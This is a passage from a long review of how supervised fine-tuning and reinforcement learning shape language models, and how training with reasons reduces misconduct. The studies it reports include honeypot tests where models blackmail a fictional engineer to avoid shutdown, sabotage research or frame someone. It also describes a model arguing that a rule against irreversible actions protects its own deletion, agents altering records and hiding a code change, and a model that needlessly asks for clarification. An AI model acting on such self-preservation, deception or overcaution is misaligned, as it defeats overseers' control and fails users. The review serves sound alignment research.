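| Card game, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in words | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The largest changes are the losses under SFT. In navigation, SFT destroyed an ability the model already had, which is a failure of retention. RL's gains are evidence of generalisation because practice under one rule improved performance under another, but they were about three points in the card game.

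The gains were larger when the rule stayed the same and only the images changed. After practice with black suits, the RL student's success with red suits rose from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. The students also practised on routes in New York and were tested on a benchmark of only 18 routes across nine cities. The RL student completed 14 routes (77.8%), up from three (16.7%) before practice, while the SFT student completed two (11.1%).

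RL's gain in the card game also depended on repeated attempts. With the same amount of computation, RL improved performance under the unfamiliar rule by 0.48 points when the program checked one attempt per hand and by 5.99 points when it checked ten. A hand counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, so RL may partly have taught the model to make better use of the program's verdicts. Chu and colleagues also added failed attempts and verdicts to the SFT prompts, but performance under the unfamiliar rule still fell.

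In navigation, both students were supervised at every step, so this is not a comparison of close and loose supervision. The program rewarded or penalised each action the RL student took. The SFT student received an expert's action for each step, regardless of what it would have done itself. Strictly speaking, only the RL student received corrections, because the SFT student was learning from demonstrations.

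RL still needed some SFT first. Without it, every RL run on the card game failed, because the original model wrote long, rambling answers from which the program could not extract a formula to reward. In one case it began writing Python code to search for a solution. RL also could not restore the lost ability when too much SFT had already reduced the model's accuracy under the unfamiliar navigation rule to below 1%. Chu and colleagues add that the need for SFT depends on the model, since DeepSeek's researchers had found that their model did not need it.

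### Instructions that never changed

Later that year, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that the training data were at fault. Every training prompt had stated the same rule, so a model could ignore that part of the prompt without making a mistake. They repeated the card game with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them.

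To test this explanation, they stated a new rule in the prompt but scored the answers by the old one. A model that ignored the stated rule would do well on this trick version. In Sokoban, Qwen had learned to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right". When the prompt asked for numbers instead, it solved 93% of puzzles under the old rule and none under the new one. Llama behaved the same way on both tasks. Qwen behaved differently in the card game. It scored 1% on the trick version and still solved about a quarter of hands when the face cards counted as 5 or 7. The explanation therefore fits three of the four cases.

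Lin and colleagues then varied the instructions during training. In Sokoban, they replaced the names of the four moves with random words, and each prompt explained what the new words meant. In the card game, they gave the face cards several sets of values, such as 8 for all three, or 7, 8 and 9. In other runs, they trained on answers that included a chain of thought instead of bare answers. The table gives Llama's success rates in the card game.

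| Training | Familiar rule | Face cards count as 7 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on bare answers | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| The same, with varied rules | 82% | 72% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT on chains of thought | 96% | 93% | 86% | 18% |
| The same, with varied rules | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% |
| Brief SFT, then RL | 92% | 83% | 76% | 37% |

Llama learned from varied rules to read the instruction, but the varied rules barely helped on the test that Chu and colleagues had used (the fourth column), where Qwen's score rose only from 6% to 7%. That test gave the face cards new values and also required arithmetic with numbers above 10, which had not appeared in training. Nearly all the improvement on it came from the chains of thought, so Lin and colleagues' claim that varied prompts effectively resolve the earlier failures is overstated for this test.

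In Sokoban, varied instructions helped Qwen more than chains of thought did when arbitrary symbols stood for the moves. It solved 22% of puzzles after training on chains of thought, 84% after training on bare answers with varied instructions, and 100% after training on both chains of thought and varied instructions. On a larger grid with two boxes, which required planning further ahead, varied instructions lowered its success with bare answers from 19% to 9%, but with chains of thought and varied instructions together it solved 40%.

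The chains of thought came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which Lin and colleagues had first trained with RL on the same tasks. They sampled 16 answers to each question and kept the correct ones, so the SFT students were copying a model that had already practised. This shows that fixed demonstrations can pass on a method that works under new rules, but demonstrations by people or by a model without that practice might not work as well. The published scores come from each model's saved version with the best average on these same tests, which makes all the methods look better than they are.

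### Examples that RL skips

Another explanation of the gap is that the two methods learn from different examples even when they have the same training set. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, studied this with GRPO, the form of RL that Lin and colleagues had also used. The model makes several attempts at each question, and training compares each attempt's reward, *r_i*, with the rewards of the whole group:

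$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes an attempt more likely if *A_i* is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so *A_i* is 1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so *A_i* is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) SFT, by contrast, trains on every example and makes its largest updates on the hard ones.

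Lu and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to name the object in a photograph or to locate an object from a description. They sorted the training examples into easy, medium and hard by whether the model got all, some or none of eight attempts right, then used SFT on equal numbers of each. For the 7B model, the hard examples raised accuracy on new photographs by 7.1 points but cut accuracy on drawings and other artistic images by 14.1. The medium examples raised accuracy on new photographs by 7.3 points and on artistic images by 1.4.

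The researchers then compared SFT and RL on the full training sets with SFT on filtered ones. The table shows average results across four OOD tests, which used artistic images, misleading photographs and two other collections of object descriptions.

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before (brief initial SFT only) | 57.7% | 59.1% |
| SFT on all examples | 56.5% | 57.6% |
| RL on all examples | 58.3% | 59.5% |
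| SFT on medium examples | 59.0% | 60.4% |
| SFT on easy and medium examples | 59.4% | 61.1% |

(The paper prints 62.1% for the last figure, but the four scores beside it average 61.1%.) On these tests, RL left both models within a point of their starting scores. It beat ordinary SFT largely because ordinary SFT lowered those scores. SFT without the hard examples did better than RL, but improved on the starting score by only about two points.

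Filtering out the hard examples before SFT lowered the 7B model's accuracy on the trained task, naming new photographs, from 93.7% to 91.4%. SFT on filtered data also did not always match RL. Most of these runs used LoRA, but with full-parameter training of the 3B model, RL reached 50.6% on artistic images, compared with 45.0% for SFT on medium-difficulty examples.

The student seems to need correction most on the hard examples, because it never gets them right. This kind of RL cannot learn from them until an attempt succeeds. SFT can, but the 7B model scored 3.7 points lower on artistic images when hard examples made up just 5% of the training set than when there were none. The training targets in that experiment were labels without reasoning. When a larger model supplied full reasoning for school science and maths questions, training on medium examples alone still beat training on everything,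 but by only about 1.5 points.

### Whether every token should count equally

The same problem arises within a single target, where some tokens are much less probable than others. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that SFT's update can be rewritten as a form of RL, as if the model sampled its own answers and earned a reward only for reproducing the target exactly. That reward is 1 divided by the target's probability, so a very improbable target produces a very large update.

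Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), cancels this division by multiplying each token's loss by the probability that the model currently gives the token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{DFT}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_t \text{sg}\left[\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The symbol sg means that training treats the multiplier as a fixed number. A model computes a score for every possible next token, then turns the scores into probabilities. If the target token has probability *p*, SFT pushes its score up in proportion to 1 − *p*, and DFT in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). In the earlier example, the corrected digit "6" had a probability of 0.2, so its push falls from 0.8 under SFT to 0.16 under DFT. "Four", the first word of the reworded line "Four seventeens make 68", had a probability of 0.02, so its push falls from 0.98 to 0.02. DFT pushes hardest on tokens with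 a probability of one half, much as a model trained with GRPO learns only from questions that it sometimes gets right.

Wu and colleagues trained several models on 100,000 maths solutions and tested them on five other sets of maths problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.9% accuracy before training, 18.0% after SFT and 31.6% after DFT. On olympiad problems, SFT reduced the model's accuracy from 15.9% to 12.6%, while DFT raised it to 27.1%. The tokens that DFT left with very low probabilities were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let". This supports the idea that much of what SFT trains is wording that has little to do with the solution.

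But DFT did worse on questions of fact. Ordinary SFT raised a model's accuracy on a set of real users' questions from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. If a model hasn't learned a fact, it gives the right answer a low probability, so DFT barely teaches it. Wu and colleagues conclude that DFT tends to reinforce the answers a model is already likely to give. A correction is often meant to change those answers.

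*What Should SFT Learn?* starts from this objection. An improbable token may be noise, or it may be the very decision that the target was meant to teach. To tell these apart, the method asks how much the problem itself helps to predict each token. The original model processes the target twice, with the same preceding text each time, but sees the problem only once. If it gives the token a probability of *p*₀ with the problem and *p*₀⁻ without it, the information score is

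$$c = \frac{\log p_0 - \log p_0^-}{-\log p_0^-}$$

with negative values set to zero. A score near 1 means that the problem removes nearly all of the model's uncertainty about the token. The weight on the token's loss then depends on both this score and the current probability, *p*:

$$w = \frac{p\,(e^{c/\lambda}-1)}{1+p\,(e^{c/\lambda}-1)}$$

The constant λ, set to 0.3, limits how far each update moves the model. The next table shows the three methods applied to 17 × 24 at the start of training, again with invented probabilities.

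| Target token | Probability with the problem | Probability without it | SFT weight | DFT weight | Selective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "17", opening the usual solution | 0.6 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| "25", opening the full rewrite by way of 25 × 17 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| "6", after "17 × 4 =" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

The selective method gives "17" nearly full weight because the model could hardly have predicted it without the problem. It also teaches the opening of the rewrite a little more strongly than DFT does. But it gives no weight to the corrected digit, because "17 × 4 =" is enough to work out the 6 without the original problem. A corrector who changed only that digit would have taught the model nothing about it. The method's tests used complete demonstrations, where this weakness may matter less.

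On such demonstrations the method worked well. After training on 30,000 maths solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B made 16 attempts at each problem in six test sets.

| Training | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 55.6% |
| SFT | 19.7% | 49.4% |
| DFT | 31.7% | 51.1% |
| Selective weights | 38.5% | 63.5% |

SFT and DFT raised the model's average accuracy but reduced the range of problems it could solve at all. Selective weighting improved both. On a smaller model, selective weighting averaged 31.5%, compared with 30.5% for the best RL method tested. With 1,000 demonstrations it averaged 28.9%, more than ordinary SFT or DFT achieved with 100,000. The models were trained and tested only on maths, so these results are little evidence about abilities in other subjects.

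### What the model forgets

Shenfeld and colleagues measured that kind of loss directly. Besides the digit experiment described earlier, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or using software tools. They ran SFT and RL with many settings so that they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Scores on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, programming and following instructions, hardly changed under RL. Under SFT they fell as the model improved on its new task, most steeply when that task was maths. The same contrast appeared when a robot model was trained to pick up a can and tested on opening and closing drawers.

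They explain this by saying that RL tends to find the solution closest to what the model already does. Suppose a model solves 17 × 24 correctly by the usual method 60% of the time, correctly by way of 25 × 17 another 10%, and wrongly 30%. If training only removes the wrong answers, the shares of the two methods become 86% and 14%. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is then −log 0.7, or 0.36, the lowest possible for a distribution that is always right. SFT on a person's rewrite that uses the second method would push that method towards 100%, where the divergence is −log 0.1, or 2.30. Both models would always be right, but the second would have diverged more than six times as much from the original. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that a common type of RL converges to the closest correct solution under certain simplifying conditions.

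RL seems to preserve old abilities more because the model learns from its own current answers than because RL, unlike SFT, can penalise wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the chemistry questions. A form of RL that only reinforced right answers preserved old abilities about as well as full RL, while training on fixed examples of both right and wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

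This fits the earlier result from *Retaining by Doing*, in which training on answers the model wrote beforehand did not prevent forgetting, but training on fresh ones reduced it. The original model's correct answers should be the closest targets available, but a dataset contains only a few for each question. A likely reason for the forgetting is that repeated passes push the model towards those exact texts, even if it would originally have written many others. Fresh answers keep restoring some of that variety, and the developer does not have to generate them after every update.

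Fixed data can sometimes preserve old abilities as well as RL does. Shenfeld and colleagues also used SFT to train a model on the outputs of one that had already been through RL, and the new model matched RL's balance between learning and forgetting. Training on the student's own attempts doesn't guarantee retention either. Kong and colleagues trained a student that way, and it still lost most of its ability to serve customers.

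Staying close to the original model also does not ensure that new learning will transfer, since a model that never changed would forget nothing but also learn nothing. Lin and colleagues added a penalty to SFT for moving away from the original model's parameters or token probabilities. When the training targets were bare answers, the penalty helped the students follow unfamiliar instructions, but less than varied prompts did. It could also slightly reduce their performance on the trained task and on harder versions of it.

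## Correcting conduct: examples of good behaviour and the reasons for it

A program can check whether a formula equals 24, but nobody can write one that checks whether a model behaves well in every situation it might meet. Developers also cannot list all those situations in advance, so they correct the model's conduct in some cases and hope that the improvement carries over to the rest. That may depend on whether the training answers explain the right action as well as show it.

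### Eighty answers written by hand

In an early OpenAI study, *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) used very few examples to try to stop GPT-3 from producing slurs and stereotypes. They wrote down the position the model should take on each of eight sensitive topics and composed 80 questions, which a professional writer answered in 40 to 340 words each. Ten questions covered topics on which GPT-3 had done badly, such as what makes a person beautiful. The other 70 were general, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. After a first round of tests, the researchers revised the set to address the model's remaining weaknesses.

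Human raters then scored answers to 40 new questions by how well they matched the written positions. The fine-tuned models scored higher than both the original models and models fine-tuned on passages from books and Wikipedia, and the effect grew with model size. But the new questions covered the same eight topics in the same format. *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), OpenAI's summary of the study, left open how well the method would work on real users' questions. The training also introduced new biases, such as a tendency to associate Jewish people with intelligence. Solaiman and Dennison did not vary whether the answers gave reasons, so their study can't show what made the behaviour carry over.

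### Refusals with and without reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic varied the reasoning in the training answers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had reported in 2025 that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Such tests, called honeypots, give the model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, the model handles a company's email. The emails show that an employee named Kyle is about to decommission the model and is having an affair.

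Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of attempts, averaged over three honeypot tests that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. To reduce this, the researchers first had Claude generate similar scenarios and respond to them, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it did not misbehave, and fine-tuned the model on these. Every example showed the right action in a situation much like the tests, but the rate of misconduct fell only to 15%.

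The researchers then added an instruction to Claude's prompt while it responded to the scenarios, and removed it before training. The most effective instruction told Claude to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to people. They again kept only transcripts in which Claude refused the bait.

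| Training data | Tokens | Average misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The number of examples doesn't explain the difference between 15% and 3%, because the results were similar when the researchers cut the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each. Familiar wording doesn't explain it either, since the plain refusals were closer to the model's usual output.

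The extra instruction may have changed more than the reasoning. In one plain refusal, an AI that assesses damaged boats considered sabotaging a rival system and weighed this mainly against its goals of safety and speed, but it added that sabotage would compromise its integrity, so even this answer included a reason. In an answer collected with the instruction, an AI recognised that altering performance data would be falsifying records, then planned to document the problem and raise it through the proper channels. This answer contains more ethical reasoning, but it also shows a better course of action. Training on such answers with the reasoning removed would help separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the better action.

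### Advice on somebody else's dilemma

Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from conversations that looked quite different from the test. In the "difficult advice" data, a user asks the model what to do when they could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The model only gives advice and has no goal of its own to protect.

In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act without human approval on more of the network. Attacks now move faster than the staff can respond, but an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers by accident. Claude declines to pick a threshold for automation and explains why the operators and executives should decide. It then suggests automating defences that are easy to reverse, and asks whether a quicker approval process would solve the problem.

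People did not write these conversations. Claude produced them in four main stages:

1. It took a principle from Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should think and behave, and invented a situation that would test it.
2. It drafted the user's message, then reviewed and rewrote it to sound more realistic.
3. It answered the message with an extra instruction to follow the constitution.
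4. A new instance of Claude read the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

The last stage corrects each answer as a whole, not step by step. When Kutasov and colleagues left this stage out, misconduct on the honeypots was 19%, compared with about 1% for the full method. Leaving out the rewriting of the user's message raised misconduct only to 2%, which was within the margin of error.

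The uncorrected answers therefore achieved very little, since the model's rate before training was 22%. They came from the same kinds of conversation, and Claude had written them under an instruction to follow the constitution. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on data it had generated itself, so the corrections did not depend on a more capable model. The benefit seems to have come from comparing a finished answer with the written principle. In the honeypot scenarios, by contrast, an extra instruction reduced misconduct to 3% without any rewriting. The quality of the answers may matter more when the training situations are less like the test, but the two instructions also differed.

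### How training close to the test can hide a fault

A honeypot is useful because misconduct there may indicate misconduct elsewhere, and training on similar scenarios can break that connection. Suppose a model misbehaves in 22% of tests and in 22% of untested situations. One kind of training reduces both figures to 1%, while another reduces the first to 1% but the second only to 20%. Both resulting models get the same test result, although the second still has most of the fault, and the test now reveals that fault less well than it did before training.

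Kutasov and colleagues therefore compared the trained models on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. The model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score, ahead of the models trained on about 30 million and 85 million tokens of honeypot scenarios.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on synthetic honeypots, and its blackmail rate was near zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on those scenarios. These models differed in many other ways, so the comparison of the experimental models is better evidence.

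The difficult advice data was not entirely independent of the test. To generate it, the researchers started from a summary of the model's fault (a willingness to take extreme action for its own interests) and asked Claude for relevant principles. They also tried many datasets and singled out this one partly for its honeypot score. The conversations were new in form, but they addressed a weakness the researchers already knew about.

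The results also call for caution because Anthropic was testing its own models, mostly with its own tests, and the three honeypots were artificial. Pretraining ended before the original blackmail study was published, so the models could not have learned about the study there, but they might still have recognised that the situation was staged. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in other scenarios. Anthropic reported that agents in later workplace simulations altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript.

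Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports similar transfer in Gemini 3 Flash. After researchers fine-tuned the model on single-turn difficult-advice conversations, its conduct improved on all four tests of new situations, though by varying amounts. In one test, the model played a therapist whose client pressed it to endorse a delusion. In another, it handled emails that threatened its autonomy. The report is informal, but the result makes it less likely that the effect depends on something peculiar to Claude.

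### From correcting cases to stating principles

In the 2021 study, a person wrote every training answer. In the Anthropic experiment, people wrote the principles and the instructions for generating data, while the model wrote the situations, the answers and the corrections. Other developers also write down their principles. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how models should behave.

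People still corrected the model's work, but one correction could apply to thousands of examples. Kutasov and colleagues noticed that the generated users often introduced themselves by name, gave more background than real people would, and organised their messages too neatly. They described these faults in a note to Claude, which used it to revise the messages.

Correcting examples one at a time also makes some mistakes easier to miss. Google DeepMind's researchers wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a question was unclear, so they generated examples in which it did. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when asked what 1 + 1 was, because the dataset contained too few cases in which the right response was to answer. Correcting single examples would not have revealed this, so the researchers had a model search batches of conversations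 for patterns that occurred too often.

They also recommend spending money on the most capable models for criticising and rewriting answers, which they consider the most important stage. This agrees with Anthropic's ablation, although they generally did not test the stages of their own method separately.

### Explanations read before the examples

If people mainly supply principles, they must also decide how to explain them and when the model should learn them. Kutasov and colleagues had some success with explanations given separately from answers. They trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well, then fine-tuned it on ordinary conversations. Its blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents and stories.

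In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) studied this approach in more detail. Midtraining comes between pretraining on general text and fine-tuning on examples. They used this stage to train the model on synthetic documents, such as memos, reports and blog posts, that discussed how it should behave and why. These documents can change what the model learns from examples of good behaviour, although they are not corrections themselves.

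The clearest demonstration comes from Li and colleagues, who trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on documents explaining why the model preferred certain cheeses. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to affordability, and the other's to support for American culture. Both copies then received the same fine-tuning on statements such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. On new questions about art, transport and fashion, the first copy's answers favoured cheaper and more accessible things, while the second copy gave more pro-American answers to questions about politics and culture.

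The cheese examples were consistent with either value, so they could not show the model which one to learn. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that the documents had to present the preferences as a consequence of the value, and that mentioning the two together was not enough.

Li and colleagues then applied the method to email agents that misbehave when threatened with replacement. The examples were single exchanges with a user, while in the tests the model had to read many emails, use tools and discover the threat for itself. The table shows average misconduct.

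| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of the kinds below | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Explanatory documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The documents also reduced the number of examples needed for a given result. With 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer if the examples had no written reasoning, and 10 times fewer if they did. When Li and colleagues used up to 80,000 examples with reasoning, Qwen3 reached almost zero misconduct without the documents too. The documents may therefore substitute for more good examples, at least on this test.

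In the online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers explained that the misconduct experiments used models that had already been trained to follow instructions. The method normally trains a model on the documents before it learns to act as an assistant, as in the cheese experiment.

#### Reasons compared with more detailed rules

Explanations make a set of principles longer, so their benefit could come from the extra detail. Li and colleagues tested this with three versions of the same five rules. The first gave the rules alone, the second added the reasons for them, and the third instead added more specific rules until it was as long as the second. Each version had the same amount of midtraining and fine-tuning data.

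Adding either reasons or more specific detail to the rules reduced misconduct. Reasons had a clearer advantage in stopping the models from twisting the rules to justify harm. For example, one model argued that a rule meant to prevent irreversible actions applied to its own deletion. Qwen2.5 twisted the rules in 20% of its responses with the bare rules, 12% with more specific rules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and zero. A model that knows a rule's purpose is less able to misread it, but more specific rules also helped.

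### Attempts to repeat the results

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese study with six models. They wanted to know whether the documents changed what the models learned from the cheese examples, or simply made them more pro-American or more interested in affordability regardless of the examples. For a trait *T*, such as the share of answers that favour affordable things, they calculated

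$$\text{interaction} = T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{examples}} - T_{\text{documents}} + T_{\text{neither}}$$

Suppose a model favours affordable things 40% of the time with neither kind of training, 45% after the cheese examples, 60% after the documents and 80% after both. Alone, the examples add 5 points and the documents add 20, so both together would give 65% if the effects added up. The interaction is the 15-point difference between 65% and the actual 80%.

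Of the 12 such estimates, from six models and two values, six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were statistically indistinguishable from zero. For the Llama model, the interaction was 16 points for pro-American values, but there was no sign of one for affordability. Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring, and they trained each model only once, so this was not an exact replication. The results suggest the effect is real in some models but too inconsistent to rely on.

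The misconduct results replicated better. When Baines and colleagues tested the models that Li and colleagues had released, the scores were close to the published figures. A newly trained version of Qwen2.5 had a misconduct rate of 6%. But this low rate depended on consistently good examples. Misconduct rose to 31% when 2% of the examples showed conduct that contradicted the principles, and to 67% when 20% did, which was about the same as before the training. Without the documents, the rate was 65% when only 2% of the examples were bad, so the documents still offered some protection.

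#### A few examples against many documents

Baines and colleagues found a larger effect of this kind in an experiment set in an invented shipping business. The model had to assign crews to trading runs, either by choosing the cheapest crew or by following a charter that divided the work fairly among qualified crews. They first trained the model on 190 million tokens of documents about one of these policies, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both policies led to the same choice of crew.

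In new cases where the policies disagreed, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning, but replaced 164 of the examples with cases in which the right answer was the cheapest crew and not the charter's choice. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. The other 8,028 examples fitted either policy equally well, so only those 164 showed the model which policy to use. A few corrections can thus outweigh a long explanation if they show which policy to follow and the other examples don't.

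The documents also only partly taught rules that the examples never showed. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples covered five of the charter's seven deciding rules. Models learned these five fully, whether or not they had been trained on documents about the charter. On the other two rules, the documents raised the success rate of GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model tested, from 19% to 53%, and that of a 27-billion-parameter model from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two rules without worked cases, so part of the benefit of midtraining also came from examples.

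#### Other kinds of training

The later training method can also weaken the effect of documents. When Baines and colleagues trained on the ambiguous shipping cases using RL without written reasoning, the charter documents made a difference of only 8 points, compared with 34 under SFT. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a related failure. Researchers trained a model on about 340 million tokens of stories and articles in which AIs behaved well, then trained it with RL on maths, coding and other reasoning tasks. The model did better on questions close to the documents, but not on realistic tasks for agents. In ordinary conversations it did about as well as a model trained on documents about AIs behaving badly.

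The documents described fictional cases rather than a set of principles, and no examples of good conduct followed them, so this was not a direct test of the method in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Kutasov and colleagues used RL aimed at preventing harm along with documents about the constitution, and found that the benefit persisted. At Google DeepMind, midtraining improved results on most of the researchers' tests but took weeks to get working, and early versions of the model could state the desired traits without reliably showing them in conversation.

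RL can also teach good conduct that generalises, as SFT with written reasons can. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, used RL to reward beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. They report improvements that extended beyond the subjects used in training and persisted when users tried to provoke bad behaviour.

Whichever method developers use, asking a model about its principles is a poor way to check the result. In the shipping experiment, the model trained on 164 contrary examples usually chose the cheapest crew, yet in conversation it endorsed the charter about as often as the model trained without them.

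## Whether lessons from human learners carry over

Reasons help people learn as well as models, so it is tempting to predict the effects of correcting a model from what teachers know about people. One common argument of this kind warns against correcting too much:

1. People who receive a correction after every attempt learn less well than people who receive fewer.
2. This is because they come to rely on the correction.
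3. Models learn from supervision in a relevantly similar way.
4. Heavy correction should therefore make a model worse at tasks on which nobody corrects it.

If any of the first three claims is false, this argument no longer supports the conclusion, though experiments on models could still show that the conclusion is true.

### The guidance hypothesis

The claim about people comes mainly from research on how they learn movements. In 1984, Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed what researchers now call the guidance hypothesis. It concerns feedback from an outside source, such as a coach telling a golfer how far a putt missed. The golfer also sees the ball and feels the stroke, and could learn from that alone.

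Fujii, Lulic and Chen (2016), in *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, break the hypothesis into three assumptions. The first is that people who get outside feedback on every attempt come to rely on it and neglect their own senses. The second is that people who get feedback less often have to use their senses in between, so they cope better when the feedback stops. The third is that frequent feedback leads people to correct errors too small to matter, which makes their movements more erratic.

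If these assumptions hold, people who get constant feedback should do better during practice but worse afterwards. Researchers therefore test learners without feedback, usually a few minutes after practice and again at least a day later.

Winstein and Schmidt reported some of the best-known supporting evidence in 1990. In an experiment with 58 people, those who got feedback on half their attempts did better than those who got it on all of them. In *Does Frequent Augmented Feedback Really Degrade Learning?*, Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) put the difference at 0.67 standard deviations. If the two groups were equal in size, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.2, so the true benefit could be very small or very large. In another of Winstein and Schmidt's experiments, feedback on every attempt did no harm.

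A later study by Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite (1994), *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, tested a situation closer to that of a person taking over from a robot. Some people learned a movement with physical guidance towards the target, while others were only told how they had done. Within each group, some got help often and others got less and less of it. Frequent physical guidance led to the worst performance when help stopped. Frequent help of either kind led to the least accurate performance on a transfer test, which changes the task and so resembles a mild OOD test.

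### Experiments that found something else

Fujii and colleagues expected to confirm the hypothesis but found the opposite. They asked 20 people wearing eye masks to reach for a target with an unusual arm movement, similar to a hook punch in boxing. A tone grew louder as the movement departed from the intended pattern. Ten people heard the tone on all 100 practice attempts, and ten heard it on every other attempt. When the tone stopped, the group that had always heard it made smaller errors, both immediately and the next day. The two groups' movements were about equally variable.

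People also learned better with more feedback in *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*, in which 27 people practised a complex movement for two days and took a test without feedback on the third. Those who had received feedback on every attempt did best, followed by those who had received it on half their attempts, then those who had received none. The study concludes that frequent feedback helps people learn complex skills, at least until they reach a certain level of expertise.

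Marco-Ahulló, Villarrasa-Sapiña and colleagues (2024) found in *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning* that an intermediate amount of feedback worked best for 60 adults balancing on a seesaw that tilted forwards and backwards. Each person made 12 half-minute attempts, and a screen showed them how far they were from level on all, two-thirds, one-third or none of the attempts. Only the two-thirds group improved on its starting level, and it kept the improvement the next day. The group with full feedback got worse overnight.

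Marco-Ahulló and colleagues take this as support for the guidance hypothesis. Their analysis found that the groups changed differently over time, but found no significant difference between any two groups on any test. An improvement that is significant in one group and not in another is weak evidence that the groups differ. No group got better at keeping level on a seesaw that tilted sideways, so even with the most successful amount of feedback, people learned something quite narrow.

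Reducing correction can also change what people learn. *Reducing Knowledge of Results about Relative versus Absolute Timing* followed up earlier suggestions that less frequent feedback helps people learn a movement's general pattern but makes them worse at its exact values. Participants practised three movements that had the same rhythm but took different lengths of time. Those who received feedback about the rhythm on half their attempts learned more effectively than those who received it every time. This is the human result most relevant to generalisation because the rhythm, unlike the duration, carries over from one movement to another.

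*From Classroom to Context Window* (Arif, 2026) describes a study of written corrections in which Deng and colleagues divided 47 students of English in Hong Kong into three groups for an eight-week course. The first group received corrections of certain types of error, with a code naming each type. The second received corrections of every error, without codes, and the third received comments only on content and organisation. The first group's grammar improved most, while correcting every error worked no better than correcting none. The first group received fewer corrections than the second but more information with each, so either difference could explain its greater improvement.

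### The combined evidence

With so few people in each experiment, we should expect conflicting results. A meta-analysis combines many experiments to estimate the average effect. Marschall and colleagues combined 40 studies and found the predicted reversal, but it was small. Two other meta-analyses addressed the same question: McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2022), *Meta-analysis of the reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning*, and *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*. The researchers registered their plan for the second one in advance.

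The table gives the effect of reducing feedback, measured in standard deviations. A positive number means that less feedback was better. The 95% intervals are approximate and were calculated from the published test statistics.

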